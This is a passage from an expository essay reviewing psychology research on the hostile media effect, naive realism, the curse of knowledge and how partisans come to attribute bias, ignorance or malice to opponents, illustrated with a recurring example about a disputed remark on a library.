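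Hastorf and Cantril (1954, *They Saw a Game*) surveyed psychology students at both colleges a week after the game. Among Princeton students, 93% called the game rough and dirty and 86% said Dartmouth had started it. Among Dartmouth students, 42% called it rough and dirty, 36% said Dartmouth had started it, and about half blamed both teams. Many of these students had not watched the game and may have been repeating what they had heard. Hastorf and Cantril therefore showed the same film of it to 48 Dartmouth and 49 Princeton students, who noted every infraction they saw.

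| Average number of infractions noted | By Dartmouth's team | By Princeton's team |
|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth students | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| Princeton students | 9.8 | 4.2 |

The students almost agreed about Princeton's infractions, so nearly all the disagreement was about Dartmouth's. Loyalty doesn't explain all the data, though, because Dartmouth students rated about half of their own team's infractions as flagrant, but only about a third of Princeton's.

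The referees penalised Dartmouth 70 yards and Princeton 25, which seems to favour the Princeton students' count. But Dartmouth's newspaper replied that most of the penalties for roughing had gone against Princeton. Hastorf and Cantril declined to say who was to blame. They argued that there was no single game "out there" for people to observe, which is more than their data can support, since a player either kicked an opponent on the ground or did not, however the spectators remember it.

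One Dartmouth alumnus previewed the film before a showing to other alumni and couldn't find the infractions he had heard about. He wired the college that someone seemed to have cut an important part and asked for it by air mail. Dartmouth's Rauner Library (2024) identifies him as Norris Williamson, class of 1926. He may not have suspected anyone of dishonesty, but when the film didn't match his expectations, he doubted the film first.

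### Television coverage of the Beirut massacre

Vallone and colleagues at first found only limited evidence of the effect in news coverage. Three days before the 1980 election, they telephoned 160 voters, and 66% thought the media had been fair. Of those who saw favouritism, 89% thought it went against their own candidate. After the election, the researchers asked Carter and Reagan supporters to rate specific articles and found no general tendency to see hostile bias. Few of these people still cared much about the result, so the researchers looked for an issue that aroused stronger feelings.

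In September 1982, Christian militiamen massacred civilians in the Sabra and Chatilla refugee camps in Lebanon, just after the Israeli army had moved into West Beirut. American television covered the killings at length, including the question of how far Israel was responsible. Within weeks, Vallone and colleagues recruited 144 Stanford students, some through pro-Arab and pro-Israeli student associations. Sixty-eight called themselves generally pro-Israeli, 27 generally pro-Arab and 49 neutral or mixed. The groups already disagreed about the event, with pro-Israeli students assigning Israel 22% of the responsibility on average and pro-Arab students 57%.

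All of them watched the same six news segments, 36 minutes in total, mostly in small groups with mixed views, and then answered questions about the programmes.

| Average answer | Pro-Israeli | Neutral | Pro-Arab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of Israel (1 = biased against, 5 = fair, 9 = biased in favour) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| References to Israel that were favourable | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| References to Israel that were unfavourable | 57% | 54% | 26% |
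| Neutral viewers who would turn more against Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |
| Editors' personal views (1 = anti-Israel, 9 = pro-Israel) | 3.8 | 4.2 | 6.9 |

Each side thought the programmes favoured the other. Pro-Israeli students said the journalists blamed Israel for things they would have excused in another country and focused too much on its role. Pro-Arab students said the journalists excused Israel and focused too little on its role.

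The students' predictions about neutral viewers are harder to dismiss as special pleading. Partisans would presumably like to think that an outsider who saw the evidence would side with them, but both groups expected neutral viewers to side against them. Vallone and colleagues took this as a sign that the two sides had really perceived different programmes.

The question about the editors comes closest to measuring perceived motive. Vallone and colleagues concluded that both sides thought the slant was intentional, but they report asking only what the editors personally believed. An editor with strong opinions may still report fairly, or may slant a story without noticing.

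On both sides, students who rated themselves as better informed about the conflict saw more bias against their own side, with correlations of 0.31 for pro-Israeli students and 0.41 for pro-Arab students. Vallone and colleagues suggest that informed viewers can name more things a fair programme would have included. That seems right, and the omissions they notice may well be real, but partisans are probably better at noticing missing facts that would have helped their own side. Students who knew more also cared more, so the researchers could not fully separate the effects of knowledge and involvement.

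### What two opposite verdicts can show

The same coverage can't have both favoured and disfavoured Israel overall, so at least one group's average verdict was wrong, and both were wrong if the coverage was balanced. Showing both sides the same material lets researchers conclude this without deciding what fair coverage of a massacre would look like. But they can't tell from the two verdicts alone which side was wrong.

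The argument also assumes that both groups meant the same thing by "biased". If pro-Arab students thought fair coverage should mostly criticise Israel, and pro-Israeli students thought it should mostly criticise the militiamen, each group could be right by its own standard. Different standards are less likely to explain the estimates of favourable and unfavourable references, since the two groups described the same 36 minutes almost in reverse. But deciding whether a reference is favourable also takes some judgement.

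The neutral students' answers were closer to the pro-Israeli students' on every measure, but Vallone and colleagues advise against concluding that the coverage was slanted against Israel. American opinion had generally favoured Israel, so people who called themselves neutral may have leaned towards it without realising. Only the less knowledgeable neutral students shared the pro-Israeli view of the coverage, while those who knew about as much as the partisans gave answers midway between the two sides. Yair and Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2017), in *The Politics behind Perceptions of Political Bias*, also decline to assume that non-partisans judge bias more accurately, partly because non-partisans usually know less about the conflict.

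Finding out who was wrong would take an independent measure of the coverage, such as an analysis of its content, which Vallone and colleagues left to others.

Krismer (2020), in *The Hostile Media Effect*, distinguishes an absolute effect, in which the two sides see bias in opposite directions, from a relative one, in which they see it in the same direction but disagree about how strong it is. For example, supporters and opponents of a policy might both say that an editorial favours it, but opponents find it far more one-sided. Studies of the relative effect show that taking a side changes people's judgements, but they don't show, as studies of the absolute effect do, that at least one side has the direction wrong.

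### Memory, classification and standards

Researchers have proposed three main explanations for the effect. Suppose a news bulletin about the massacre reports that Israeli officers knew the militiamen had entered the camps and that Israel has promised an inquiry. A pro-Israeli viewer might remember the first point and forget the second, which psychologists call selective recall. The viewer might instead remember both but class the promise of an inquiry as an admission of guilt, which is selective categorisation. Under the third explanation, different standards, the viewer might agree that the bulletin contains one point against Israel and one in its favour, but think equal treatment is unfair because the militiamen did the killing. This explanation fits with naive realism, since people who take their own view for plain fact will expect a fair report to agree with it.

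Vallone and colleagues found evidence that the two groups judged bias by different standards. The groups still disagreed about bias after the researchers adjusted statistically for how favourable each student thought the content was. The groups also disagreed about the content itself, but the questions can't show whether students remembered it differently or classified it differently. A student who said that most references were unfavourable might have forgotten the favourable ones or heard them as unfavourable.

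Giner-Sorolla and Chaiken (1994), in *The Causes of Hostile Media Judgments*, tried to separate the explanations. They showed people on both sides of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and the abortion debate television coverage of those issues, then tested their memory of it and asked how biased it was. Middle East partisans again saw bias against their own side, but abortion partisans did so much less consistently. People tended to classify individual items as favourable to their own side, which should have made the coverage seem friendlier. Their existing beliefs about media bias and their attitudes to the issue accounted for their judgements of hostility.

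Later experiments had the opposite result. Ariyanto, Hornsey and Gallois (2007) summarise research in which partisans noticed and remembered the same content but classed too much of it as favourable to the other side. According to a review chapter in *The Oxford Handbook of Political Communication*, this explanation, selective categorisation, has done best in the more stringent recent tests. It is probably the strongest of the three, but Giner-Sorolla and Chaiken's contrary result is a reason for caution. More than one explanation can also apply at once, as seems to have happened in the Beirut study.

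Litovsky (2021), in *(Mis)perception of bias in print media*, tested whether closer reading makes a difference. An online sample of 102 Americans read a *New York Times* article about a knife attack on Israelis. One group first judged eight features, such as its wording, omissions and headline, with the article in front of them, then gave their overall impression of its fairness from memory. The other group did the two tasks in the reverse order.

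People saw less bias in the individual features than in the article as a whole. Those who gave their overall impression first found more bias in the features, as though they were looking for evidence to support that impression. The gap between ratings of the features and of the whole article may not show that memory was at fault, because the questions about features were more specific and came with the text. Litovsky was also the only judge of whether the article was neutral. Some of the bias that people reported was not political. Of those who thought the photograph badly chosen, 59% said it was not biased against either side.

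Loyalties can also affect what people say they saw, even when no journalist is involved. Dan Kahan and colleagues (2012), in *They Saw a Protest*, showed 202 Americans a video of a demonstration and asked them to act as jurors in a dispute over whether the police had been right to end it. Half believed the protesters were opposing abortion outside a clinic. The other half believed they were outside a campus military recruitment centre, opposing the policy that barred openly gay people from serving. Viewers who believed the protest was about the same cause but held opposing cultural values disagreed sharply about whether the protesters had obstructed and threatened pedestrians. So did viewers who had the same cultural values but believed the protest was about different causes.

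The researchers chose at random which cause each viewer heard about, so the results can't simply mean that some kinds of people are quicker to see threats. The football study lacks this safeguard, because its researchers couldn't randomly assign students to Princeton or Dartmouth. But Kahan's jurors knew that the verdict might depend on what they said they had seen, so some may have adjusted their account to justify the verdict they wanted.

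### Who is speaking, and to whom

Changing only the label on a text can change how hostile it seems. The *Oxford Handbook* chapter describes experiments in which partisans saw hostile bias in a text presented as a newspaper article, but thought the same text supported their own views when it was presented as a student's essay. One explanation is that partisans worry about a newspaper's influence on the public, while few people will read a student's essay. But Litovsky describes a follow-up experiment in which either a small audience or a student author was enough on its own to remove the effect, so influence can't be the whole explanation.

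The author's presumed loyalties matter too. Ariyanto and colleagues gave Indonesian students an article they knew little about except which newspaper it supposedly came from. The students thought it was biased against Christians when they believed it came from a Muslim newspaper, and against Muslims when they believed it came from a Christian one. They may have skipped the details and guessed the slant from the newspaper's name, or the name may have changed how they read ambiguous passages. The *Handbook* chapter doesn't settle which explanation is right.

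Labels do not always matter so much. Kaufhold (2024) showed 1,332 Americans partisan news from the Fox News Channel and MSNBC. Partisans saw content from the other side as hostile but did not see the outlets that way. Still, if a newspaper's religion can reverse the slant that people see in a text, as in the Indonesian study, an opponent's name could make a faithful restatement look distorted and lead to an accusation of bad faith.

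### How large the effect is

Krismer's meta-analysis, a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, combined 46 comparisons from 23 studies that recorded which way people on both sides thought a specific piece of content leaned. On average, the two sides' ratings were 0.67 standard deviations apart (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.93), which is between a medium and a large effect by the usual convention.

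An earlier meta-analysis of 34 studies found a correlation of about 0.30, which converts to roughly 0.6 standard deviations. Krismer criticises its statistical methods and its inclusion of surveys that asked about news coverage in general. The two estimates are close anyway, but twelve studies appear in both, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

The Beirut study had the largest effect of all, at 2.24 standard deviations. That is more than three times the average, so the study is not typical. Its viewers had strong feelings about a recent massacre, and some belonged to campaign groups, so a large gap is not surprising.

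Krismer also found that later studies tended to report smaller effects. The 1985 result may account for part of that trend, since the next oldest studies in the sample date from 2001. Tests showed no sign of publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour striking results. But results varied a great deal between studies, and five of the 46 comparisons went in the opposite direction, so the average does not reliably predict how partisans will react to any particular report.

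### Objecting to bias that hurts one's own side

Two partisans may agree that a report is slanted but disagree about whether anyone should act on it. In surveys, most Americans in both parties say they want electoral districts drawn without partisan bias, even if bias would help their own party. In three studies with 886 participants in Israel and the United States, Yair and Sulitzeanu-Kenan (*When do we care about political neutrality?*, 2018) tested how people react when they think they have found bias.

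In the first study, Israelis read a news article about Benjamin Netanyahu, the right-wing prime minister. They said whether it was biased and whether, as its editor, they would demand a correction before publishing it. Among left-wing and right-wing voters, 49% of those who saw bias against their own side demanded a correction, compared with 21% of those who saw bias in its favour and 6% of those who saw no bias. After adjusting for how strong people thought the bias was, the first two figures were 43% and 16%.

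The second study used a real allegation that Facebook's workers had suppressed news that would interest conservatives. Yair and Sulitzeanu-Kenan asked 196 Americans how they would react if it proved true. Among liberals, 65% agreed that this would be political bias against conservatives, compared with 92% of conservatives. Among those who called it bias, 92% of conservatives and 76% of liberals wanted Facebook to change how it selected news. The gap was larger on a seven-point scale of seriousness, where conservatives averaged 5.2 and liberals 3.8. Most liberals acknowledged a bias that would help their side, but liberals considered it less serious than conservatives did.

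People in these two studies judged the direction of the bias themselves, so those who saw hostile bias may have differed in other ways from those who saw friendly bias. In the third study, the researchers randomly gave Israeli voters either a favourable or a hostile article about a speech by Netanyahu.

| Voters who demanded a correction | Article favouring Netanyahu | Article against Netanyahu |
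|---|---|---|
| Right-wing voters | 13.2% | 54.6% |
| Left-wing voters | 30.6% | 25.0% |

Right-wing voters accounted for nearly all of the difference. They were about four times as likely to object to the article hostile to their side as to the friendly one, while left-wing voters demanded corrections at similar rates for both. This doesn't prove that right-wing voters care less about neutrality, because readers overall rated the article hostile to the right as less neutral, which may have led more people on both sides to demand a correction. Averaging the two groups cancels out the effect of that difference between the articles, and shows that people were 23.5 percentage points more likely to demand a correction when an article hurt their own side.

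Those ratings also show that readers noticed slant. On a seven-point scale with 4 as neutral, where higher scores meant more bias against Netanyahu, they gave the friendly article 3.4 and the hostile one 5.3 on average. In the first study, left-wing and right-wing voters who read the same article differed by only about half a point. The two studies used different articles and readers, so the comparison is rough, but an article's content seems to have affected ratings more than the reader's politics did.

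Yair and Sulitzeanu-Kenan think that partisans ask whether a message threatens their side, as well as which side it favours. They accept that politicians sometimes allege bias as a tactic, but argue that most partisans mean what they say. For example, people sometimes report bias in their own favour, and reading a hostile article can measurably increase their stress. Someone who demands neutrality only when bias hurts them may therefore be sincere, but an opponent may think they are using a principle they do not hold, which is a common reason for accusing someone of bad faith.

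## How does honest disagreement come to look like dishonesty?

Two groups can both sincerely complain that a report is slanted against them, yet each may take the other's complaint for a tactic. In the mid-1990s the psychologists Lee Ross and Andrew Ward argued that this can happen without hostility or dishonesty on either side, because people overlook how much they interpret what they see and hear, and so look for a fault in anyone who interprets it differently.

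### The three steps of naive realism

Pronin, Gilovich and Ross (2004), in *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder*, set out the theory in three steps. First, we believe that we see objects and events as they are. Second, we expect other reasonable, attentive people with the same information to see them the same way. Third, if someone still sees them differently, we look for the cause in that person, because we assume that the events themselves determine our own response. This reasoning does little harm when two people disagree about the thermostat setting, but people also apply it to politics.

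Ross and Ward described three ways people explain why someone disagrees with them. The other person may have had "a different sample of information" (quoted in Gehlbach, Fletcher and Robinson, *Naiver Realism*, 2023), in which case sharing the information should lead to agreement. Otherwise, people assume the other person is too lazy or irrational to follow the evidence to its conclusion, or is biased by ideology or self-interest.

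People don't treat these explanations equally. According to Sherman, Nelson and Ross (2003), in *Naïve Realism and Affirmative Action*, a naive realist first assumes that dissenters lack information and will agree once they have it. If they still disagree after hearing the facts, the naive realist concludes that something is distorting their view. Ross thought this was why people put so much faith in dialogue groups. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Peace in the Middle East May Be Impossible*, he described people who expect opponents to agree once they hear how things really are, and who blame bias if they don't.

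The idea is older than Ross and Ward's work. In 1949 the social psychologist Gustav Ichheiser wrote that when other people see the world differently, we tend to explain this by attributing to them "some basic intellectual and moral defect" that stops them seeing things as they are. Solomon Asch, another social psychologist, had argued in 1940 that people who disagree may be judging different things, so that they differ about the "object of judgment" before they differ in their judgement of it. In his 1952 textbook, Asch used the phrase "naive realism" for the attitude that things simply are what they appear to be.

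Asch described the mistake that can lead to the insult Ichheiser described. Asch's point is especially useful for understanding quarrels over restatements, because two people can hear the same words and respond to different claims.

### One sentence, two meanings

Suppose Ana tells a residents' meeting that "the library can't go on as it is". She has spent a month on a plan to repair the roof and shorten the opening hours, and that is what she means. Ben used to live in a town where the council said something similar and then shut the library. He tells a neighbour that Ana wants to close theirs.

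The first step fails because Ana and Ben, though they heard the same words correctly, have each interpreted the sentence without noticing. Ana thinks it is plainly about repairs and shorter hours, while Ben takes it as a threat.

The second step fails because they had the same words but different information. Ana assumes everyone in the room had what they needed to understand her, but nobody else knew about her plan, and she doesn't know what happened in Ben's old town.

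By the third step, Ana is looking for what is wrong with Ben. She rules out ignorance because he sat through the meeting, and stupidity because he is intelligent. That leaves bias, unless he is lying. The right answer was on Ross and Ward's list, since Ben did lack information, but Ana ruled it out too early because she considered only whether he had heard what she said aloud. The list also leaves out the possibility that two well-informed, sensible people could read an ambiguous sentence differently. A naive realist would not think of that, because they see only one meaning in the sentence.

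### Real and assumed differences

If people blame disagreement on bias, they should expect their opponents to follow an ideology on every question, and so should overestimate how extreme those opponents are. Robinson, Keltner and colleagues (1995) tested this in *Actual Versus Assumed Differences in Construal* by asking people on both sides of a dispute for their own views and their guesses about each side's views.

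To study the first dispute, over abortion, the researchers recruited 27 pro-choice and 25 pro-life students from campus groups in 1989. The students read six stories about women who chose an abortion, some written to arouse more sympathy (a pregnancy after rape) than others (a pregnancy that threatened a career). They said how much sympathy they felt, then guessed how typical students on each side would answer. In a second questionnaire, 66 strongly pro-choice and 22 strongly pro-life psychology students answered questions about medical facts and the likely effects of restricting abortion.

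The second dispute concerned the death of Michael Griffith, a young Black man. In 1986 a passing car killed him as he ran from white pursuers in Howard Beach, a New York neighbourhood. At Stanford, 23 liberals, 20 conservatives and 16 politically neutral students read the same one-page summary of the case. They rated the truth of claims, including that the pursuers had deliberately chased Griffith into traffic and that he had taken cocaine that night. The researchers combined the ratings into a score from 0 to 100, where a higher score meant a view more hostile to the pursuers. The students again guessed how liberals and conservatives would answer.

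| What the students judged | Real gap between the sides | Gap assumed by pro-choice students or liberals | Gap assumed by pro-life students or conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathy for the women in the stories (points) | 2.0 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Share of abortions performed by the tenth week (percentage points) | 12.5 | 19.2 | 21.6 |
| Whether restrictions would cause more deaths from illegal abortions (percentage points agreeing) | 18 | 61 | 42 |
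| Whether most unwanted babies would be adopted (percentage points agreeing) | 45 | 43 | 35 |
| What happened at Howard Beach (points out of 100) | 9 | 37 | 36 |
| Accuracy of the defence's closing statement (points out of 100) | 29 | 48 | 49 |

The sides did disagree, but usually by much less than they supposed. The error was large on the question about deaths. Among pro-life students, 82% agreed that more women would die from illegal abortions if the law became stricter, but pro-choice students guessed that 25% would agree, and pro-life students themselves guessed 41%. In the Howard Beach study, liberals, neutrals and even conservatives expected the average conservative to be more favourable to the pursuers than any of the 20 conservatives actually was.

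The students did not exaggerate every difference. On adoption, and on whether people would use more birth control, the real gap was slightly larger than either side guessed.

The researchers also asked what had shaped people's opinions on abortion. On a seven-point scale, pro-life students rated the influence of politics at 2.2 on their own views, 4.4 on other pro-life students' views and 5.1 on pro-choice students' views. Pro-choice students gave 3.8 for themselves, 4.3 for their own side and 4.6 for the other. Both groups readily said philosophical beliefs had influenced them, but they were more inclined to see political influence in other people. In the Howard Beach study, both liberals and conservatives thought ideology had influenced other people more than themselves.

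These results fit the third step well, but they complicate Asch's point. If partisans were blind to differences in interpretation, they should have underestimated them, and Robinson and colleagues found few cases of that. The students knew that the other side saw things differently, but they attributed the difference to bias. They did not seem to think that opponents might have reasoned fairly from different facts.

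The neutral students exaggerated the gap too, putting it at 41 points on the Howard Beach score. Taking a side can't explain that, so the researchers concluded that people share an exaggerated idea of what partisans are like. *Misperceptions in Intergroup Conflict* (Chambers, Baron and Inman, 2006), a study of 88 students at the University of Iowa, however, found that on the issues each party cared about most, neutrals saw less disagreement between Republicans and Democrats than the partisans saw between themselves and their opponents. But the Iowa study counted partisans' own opinions as one end of the gap, while Robinson and colleagues asked everyone to guess the average answers of both groups. An Iowa partisan with strong opinions could therefore report a wide gap without having a mistaken picture of the two parties.

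Chambers and colleagues also found that people misjudge opponents most on the values that matter most to their own side. In their study of 199 students with strong views on abortion, pro-choice students were especially likely to underestimate pro-life students' support for reproductive freedom and freedom from government interference. Pro-life students were especially likely to underestimate pro-choice students' support for the value of human life and for responsible sexual conduct.

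That helps explain how honest people produce distorted restatements. Someone who cares deeply about libraries, and thinks the other side doesn't, will probably settle on the more alarming meaning of Ana's sentence. If Ana's opponents have an exaggerated picture of her side, they can sincerely attribute to her a view she doesn't hold.

### Guessing a whole ideology from one opinion

Sherman and colleagues tested whether people infer too much from a single opinion. They gave 78 Stanford undergraduates an invented proposal for a wealthy former student to pay the university's costs for 100 students from minority groups, at about $20 million over ten years. The undergraduates said whether Stanford should accept it, placed themselves on a nine-point scale from liberal to conservative, and guessed where its supporters and opponents would fall.

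The real gap between the two groups was 0.59 points, too small to be statistically significant, but the students guessed 3.73. Supporters and opponents made almost the same error. In a second study, with 53 students, the real gap was 0.38 points and they guessed 4.35. People also expected opponents of the proposal to be more conservative on abortion by 3.1 points, when the opponents were about a point more pro-choice, though that difference could have been due to chance. On immigration the opponents were more conservative by 1.7 points, but people guessed 4.6.

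Sherman and colleagues argue that people know about their own mixed feelings but seldom see other people's. In a heated debate, admitting doubt can look like weakness, so both sides hide their doubts and each concludes that the other has none. In their third study, 58 students from Princeton and Stanford were more optimistic about negotiating with someone on the other side after seeing that side's real views than after seeing the views they had assumed it held.

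The real gaps may have been tiny because of the setting. Only 14 students in the first study opposed the proposal, and opponents of affirmative action on a largely liberal campus are probably more liberal than opponents elsewhere. A national survey might find a wider gap and less error in the guesses. Robinson and colleagues raised a similar concern about their own small student samples. They also worried that some students had guessed the views of a typical-seeming partisan instead of the group's average, though even the most committed participants in their studies were less extreme than the guesses.

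### Forgetting what other people don't know

Once people have learned something, they find it hard to imagine not knowing it. Economists named this the curse of knowledge after an experiment in which some traders had information that others lacked. The informed traders knew this, and could have made money by predicting the others' judgments. Instead they behaved partly as though everyone had the information, and lost money. Paying people to be accurate and letting them practise only halved the error, according to *Political polarization* (Beattie and Beattie, 2023).

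The curse of knowledge also affects how clearly people think they come across. In Elizabeth Newton's 1990 experiment, people tapped out the rhythm of a well-known song and predicted that listeners would recognise it about half the time. Listeners named the song in only about 2.5% of cases, because they heard just the taps and not the tune in the tapper's head. Beattie and Beattie cite research showing that ambiguous statements can likewise seem clear to the person making them.

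In politics, the curse of knowledge could lead people to suspect their opponents' motives because the two sides know different things. Beattie and Beattie give the example of an American in 2003 who opposes the invasion of Iraq, knowing that UN inspectors have found no weapons of mass destruction. If that person assumes that supporters of the war know this too, the supporters' talk of weapons will sound like a pretext. The person may then suspect them of bad faith, thinking it more likely that they want to control Iraq's oil.

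Their own studies support parts of this account. In surveys about news stories from each side's favourite outlets, first of 449 people at rival protests in Hong Kong and later of 201 American partisans, people on both sides overestimated how many opponents had heard of the stories that their own side followed. In another study, partisans who learned new facts supporting their position rated their opponents more harshly, as the curse of knowledge predicts. But a new argument for one's own position might make the other position look worse even to someone who knows that opponents haven't heard it.

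In a more direct test, the researchers told one group of partisans about an opponent who knew the facts behind the partisans' own view, and another group about an opponent who didn't. The two groups' opinions of the opponent did not differ. In a later study, people rated both kinds of opponent and were kinder to the uninformed ones. They rated opponents in general more like the informed ones, as if they normally pictured an opponent who knew the facts. That is suggestive, but people asked to compare the two kinds of opponent can guess that the difference ought to matter. The first test avoided this problem by using separate groups.

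### Feeling well informed with half the facts

People can also misjudge an opponent when they don't realize they are missing information. A driver might honk at a car that won't move off from a stop sign, then see a mother pushing a pram across the road in front of it. Both drivers agree that nobody should run over a pram, but the one who honked assumed they could see everything relevant.

Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024), who give that example in *The illusion of information adequacy*, tested the assumption on 1,261 Americans recruited through Prolific. Everyone read an article about a fictional school whose water supply was drying up. The school could merge with another or stay separate and hope for rain. The researchers wrote three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral piece of information, and assigned people at random to one of three versions:

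- 252 people read all seven items.
- 503 people read the neutral item and the three arguments for merging.
- 506 people read the neutral item and the three arguments for staying separate.

People in the last two groups didn't know that any arguments were missing. After making a recommendation, half of them answered questions, including how adequate the information was and whether they felt competent to decide. The rest read a second article with the missing arguments and then made another recommendation.

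People who had seen only one side's arguments and people who had seen both gave similar ratings of how adequate their information was. The estimated difference was 0.00 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.021 to 0.022. All three groups also felt equally competent to decide, with ratings of about 0.8. Their recommendations, however, depended heavily on what they had read. About 88% of those who had seen only the arguments for merging recommended it, compared with 55% of those who had seen both sides and about 23% of those who had seen only the arguments against. Each group thought that most people would agree with them, with estimates from 62% to 68%. People who had seen only one side were also more confident in their recommendation than those who had seen both, at 71 out of 100 compared with 65.

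Gehlbach and colleagues wrongly expected people to stick to their first recommendation after reading the other arguments. About two thirds did, but enough changed their minds that these groups' recommendations overall were no longer distinguishable from those of people who had seen everything at the start. Ross and Ward's naive realist would hope for this result, since sharing the facts brought people closer together. The researchers point out that their readers had no reason to care about an invented school, unlike participants in earlier research on capital punishment, who already held strong opinions.

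The readers can't fairly be blamed for missing arguments whose existence the researchers had hidden. They were also curious about a second article, rating their curiosity at 70 out of 100 on average. But people in real disputes often lack information in the same way. If two readers from different groups had seen each other's recommendations, each would have felt well informed and expected most people to agree with them. How they would have judged each other is unknown, because they never met in the experiment.

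### From a wrong restatement to a deliberate one

When Ana hears what Ben told the neighbour, she knows she never proposed closing the library, and she thinks nobody could have taken her to mean that. She concludes that Ben must have understood her and changed her meaning on purpose. The evidence is stronger for some steps in this reasoning than for others.

The best-tested link is the feeling that one's meaning is obvious. Newton's tappers felt this about the songs they tapped, and other researchers have found the same feeling with ambiguous sentences. There is also decent evidence for two other links. People overestimate how much others know, as the Hong Kong and American partisans did about the news, and they attribute other people's opinions to ideology, as Robinson's students did. None of these researchers asked people to judge a restatement of their own words, so applying the results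 to Ana is an inference, though a fairly safe one.

Naive realism explains charges of dishonesty much less well, because its third step leads to a charge of bias. If Ben is biased, he really did hear a threat to the library and sincerely repeated what he heard. To accuse him of bad faith, Ana has to believe that he understood what she meant and said something else. Robinson's students made the assumption behind a charge of bias, since they thought their opponents saw things even more differently than they actually did. So the evidence most often cited for naive realism explains why people call opponents biased better than it explains why people call them liars.

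The curse of knowledge could fill the gap by leading Ana to assume that Ben knew what she knew. But Beattie and Beattie tested that part of the theory directly and found no effect. They asked people how favourably they saw an opponent, not whether they thought the opponent was honest.

People may make both assumptions, about different things. Ana could believe that ideology colours Ben's view of council spending and still think an eight-word sentence is too plain for ideology to affect how he reads it. Everybody knows that the two sides see abortion differently, but a speaker gets no warning that an ordinary sentence has a second meaning. In the refugee exchange, for instance, A may never have noticed how many things "help" could cover. This seems the most plausible way for naive realism to produce accusations of lying, but the experiments described here don't test it.

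Ben can tell Ana that he honestly took her to mean closure, but that may not help much, because people trust their own introspection more than other people's accounts of theirs. Liberman et al. (2011) also link naive realism to giving a peer's judgement too little weight, and Ben's report of how he understood the sentence is such a judgement.

Suppose Ana then explains her plan, and a week later Ben says again that she wants to close the library. She now has more reason to suspect bad faith, because he has heard what she meant. He might be lying, or he might believe that shorter hours will drive readers away until the council shuts the building, and be stating that prediction as though it were her aim. That would still be a distortion, and a careless one after her explanation, but he could make it without meaning to deceive.

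## Do people see their opponents as ignorant, biased or malicious?

When Ben says for a second time that Ana wants to close the library, she might think that he still doesn't understand her plan, that his memory of the other library biases how he interprets everything he hears about this one, or that he wants to damage her. Which explanation she believes will affect what she does next, because it is worth going over the plan again with someone who is ignorant, but probably not with someone who is malicious.

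None of these explanations implies bad faith, since even malicious people can be open about their aims. But malice and self-interest give people a reason to distort claims on purpose, so anyone who sees those motives in an opponent is close to accusing them of lying.

Some psychologists who asked people to explain their opponents found that people see them as selfish or hateful, while others found that people see them mainly as stupid. Much of the difference comes from what the researchers asked about and which answers they allowed.

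### Principle on one side, self-interest on the other

In 2005 Glenn Reeder, a social psychologist at Illinois State University, and his colleagues published four studies on how people explain opposing views about the Iraq war, abortion and gay marriage. According to a news report quoted in Overcoming Bias' *None Evil or All Evil?*, supporters and opponents of the war both thought that people who agreed with them acted from ethics and principle, while people who disagreed acted from narrow self-interest. Reeder told the reporter that we find it hard to grant that people who disagree with us "come to their conclusions in good faith".

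Across the four studies, though, the people who attributed selfish motives to the other side were mainly those highly involved in the issue. The reporter, whose article Stanford CIS (2007) also carried, compared this to sport, where people who don't care about a game roll their eyes when fans question the principles of a rival team's supporters. If Reeder's pattern holds more widely, most people who disagree about a tax or a war don't think each other selfish, but the activists on both sides do, and they do much of the arguing in public.

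A charge of self-interest can be a charge of bad faith or of bias. Someone who thinks a café owner opposes a higher minimum wage to save money may believe that the owner's talk about jobs is a pretext, which would be bad faith, or that the owner finds a weak argument convincing because of the money at stake, which would be bias. Reeder's result is compatible with either meaning.

### Love and hate

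Waytz, Young and Ginges (2014), in *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict*, asked whether people think each side fights out of love for its own group or hatred of the other.

In their first study, 285 Americans recruited online thought about conflict between the Democrats and the Republicans. Half rated how much their own party was motivated by empathy, compassion and kindness towards its own members, and how much by dislike, indifference and hatred towards the other party. The rest rated the opposing party in the same way. The researchers then put similar questions to 497 Israelis by telephone and 1,266 Palestinians face to face, asking why many Israelis supported bombing Gaza and why many Palestinians supported firing rockets into Israel.

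| Who answered | Whose motives | Love | Hate |
|---|---|---|---|
| American partisans (scale 1 to 7) | Their own party | 4.47 | 3.63 |
| | The other party | 3.53 | 4.56 |
| Israelis (scale 1 to 4) | Israelis | 3.10 | 2.30 |
| | Palestinians | 2.23 | 3.27 |
| Palestinians (scale 1 to 4) | Palestinians | 3.34 | 3.29 |
| | Israelis | 2.77 | 3.45 |

Every group said it was motivated more by love than by hate and said the reverse of its opponents, though Palestinians rated love and hate almost equally as their own motives. When they had to choose one motive, 90% of Israelis said hatred mattered more than love to Palestinians, and 83% of Palestinians said the same of Israelis.

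Waytz and colleagues use "bias" to mean a tendency in people's answers, not necessarily an error. The table allows a rough check for error by comparing each side's ratings of its opponents with the opponents' ratings of themselves. Israelis rated Palestinian hatred at 3.27, close to the 3.29 Palestinians gave themselves, but they rated Palestinian love more than a point lower than Palestinians did. Palestinians were fairly close to Israelis' own rating of their love but rated Israeli hatred more than a point higher than Israelis did. So Israelis seem to have missed a motive that Palestinians claimed, while Palestinians saw a motive that Israelis mostly denied.

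Either side's account of itself may be wrong, since people may understate their own group's hatred. Hatred does sometimes drive conflict. In *"Ingroup love" and "outgroup hate" in intergroup conflict between natural groups*, Weisel and Böhm had football fans and supporters of political parties play games in which they could keep their money, help their own group or disadvantage a rival one. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly want to help their own side. Weisel and Böhm found that hostility to the rival group also mattered, depending on how strong the enmity was, whether players had to harm the rivals or just withhold a benefit, and whether the conflict was about morality.

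Waytz and colleagues think people may underestimate their opponents' love partly because they seldom see it. People show affection among friends and family and anger in front of rivals, so each side mostly sees the other angry. Someone who meets the residents opposed to changing the library only at heated meetings never sees them reading to their children in the library. The researchers also suspect that people want to see their opponents as hateful, but their studies couldn't separate the two explanations.

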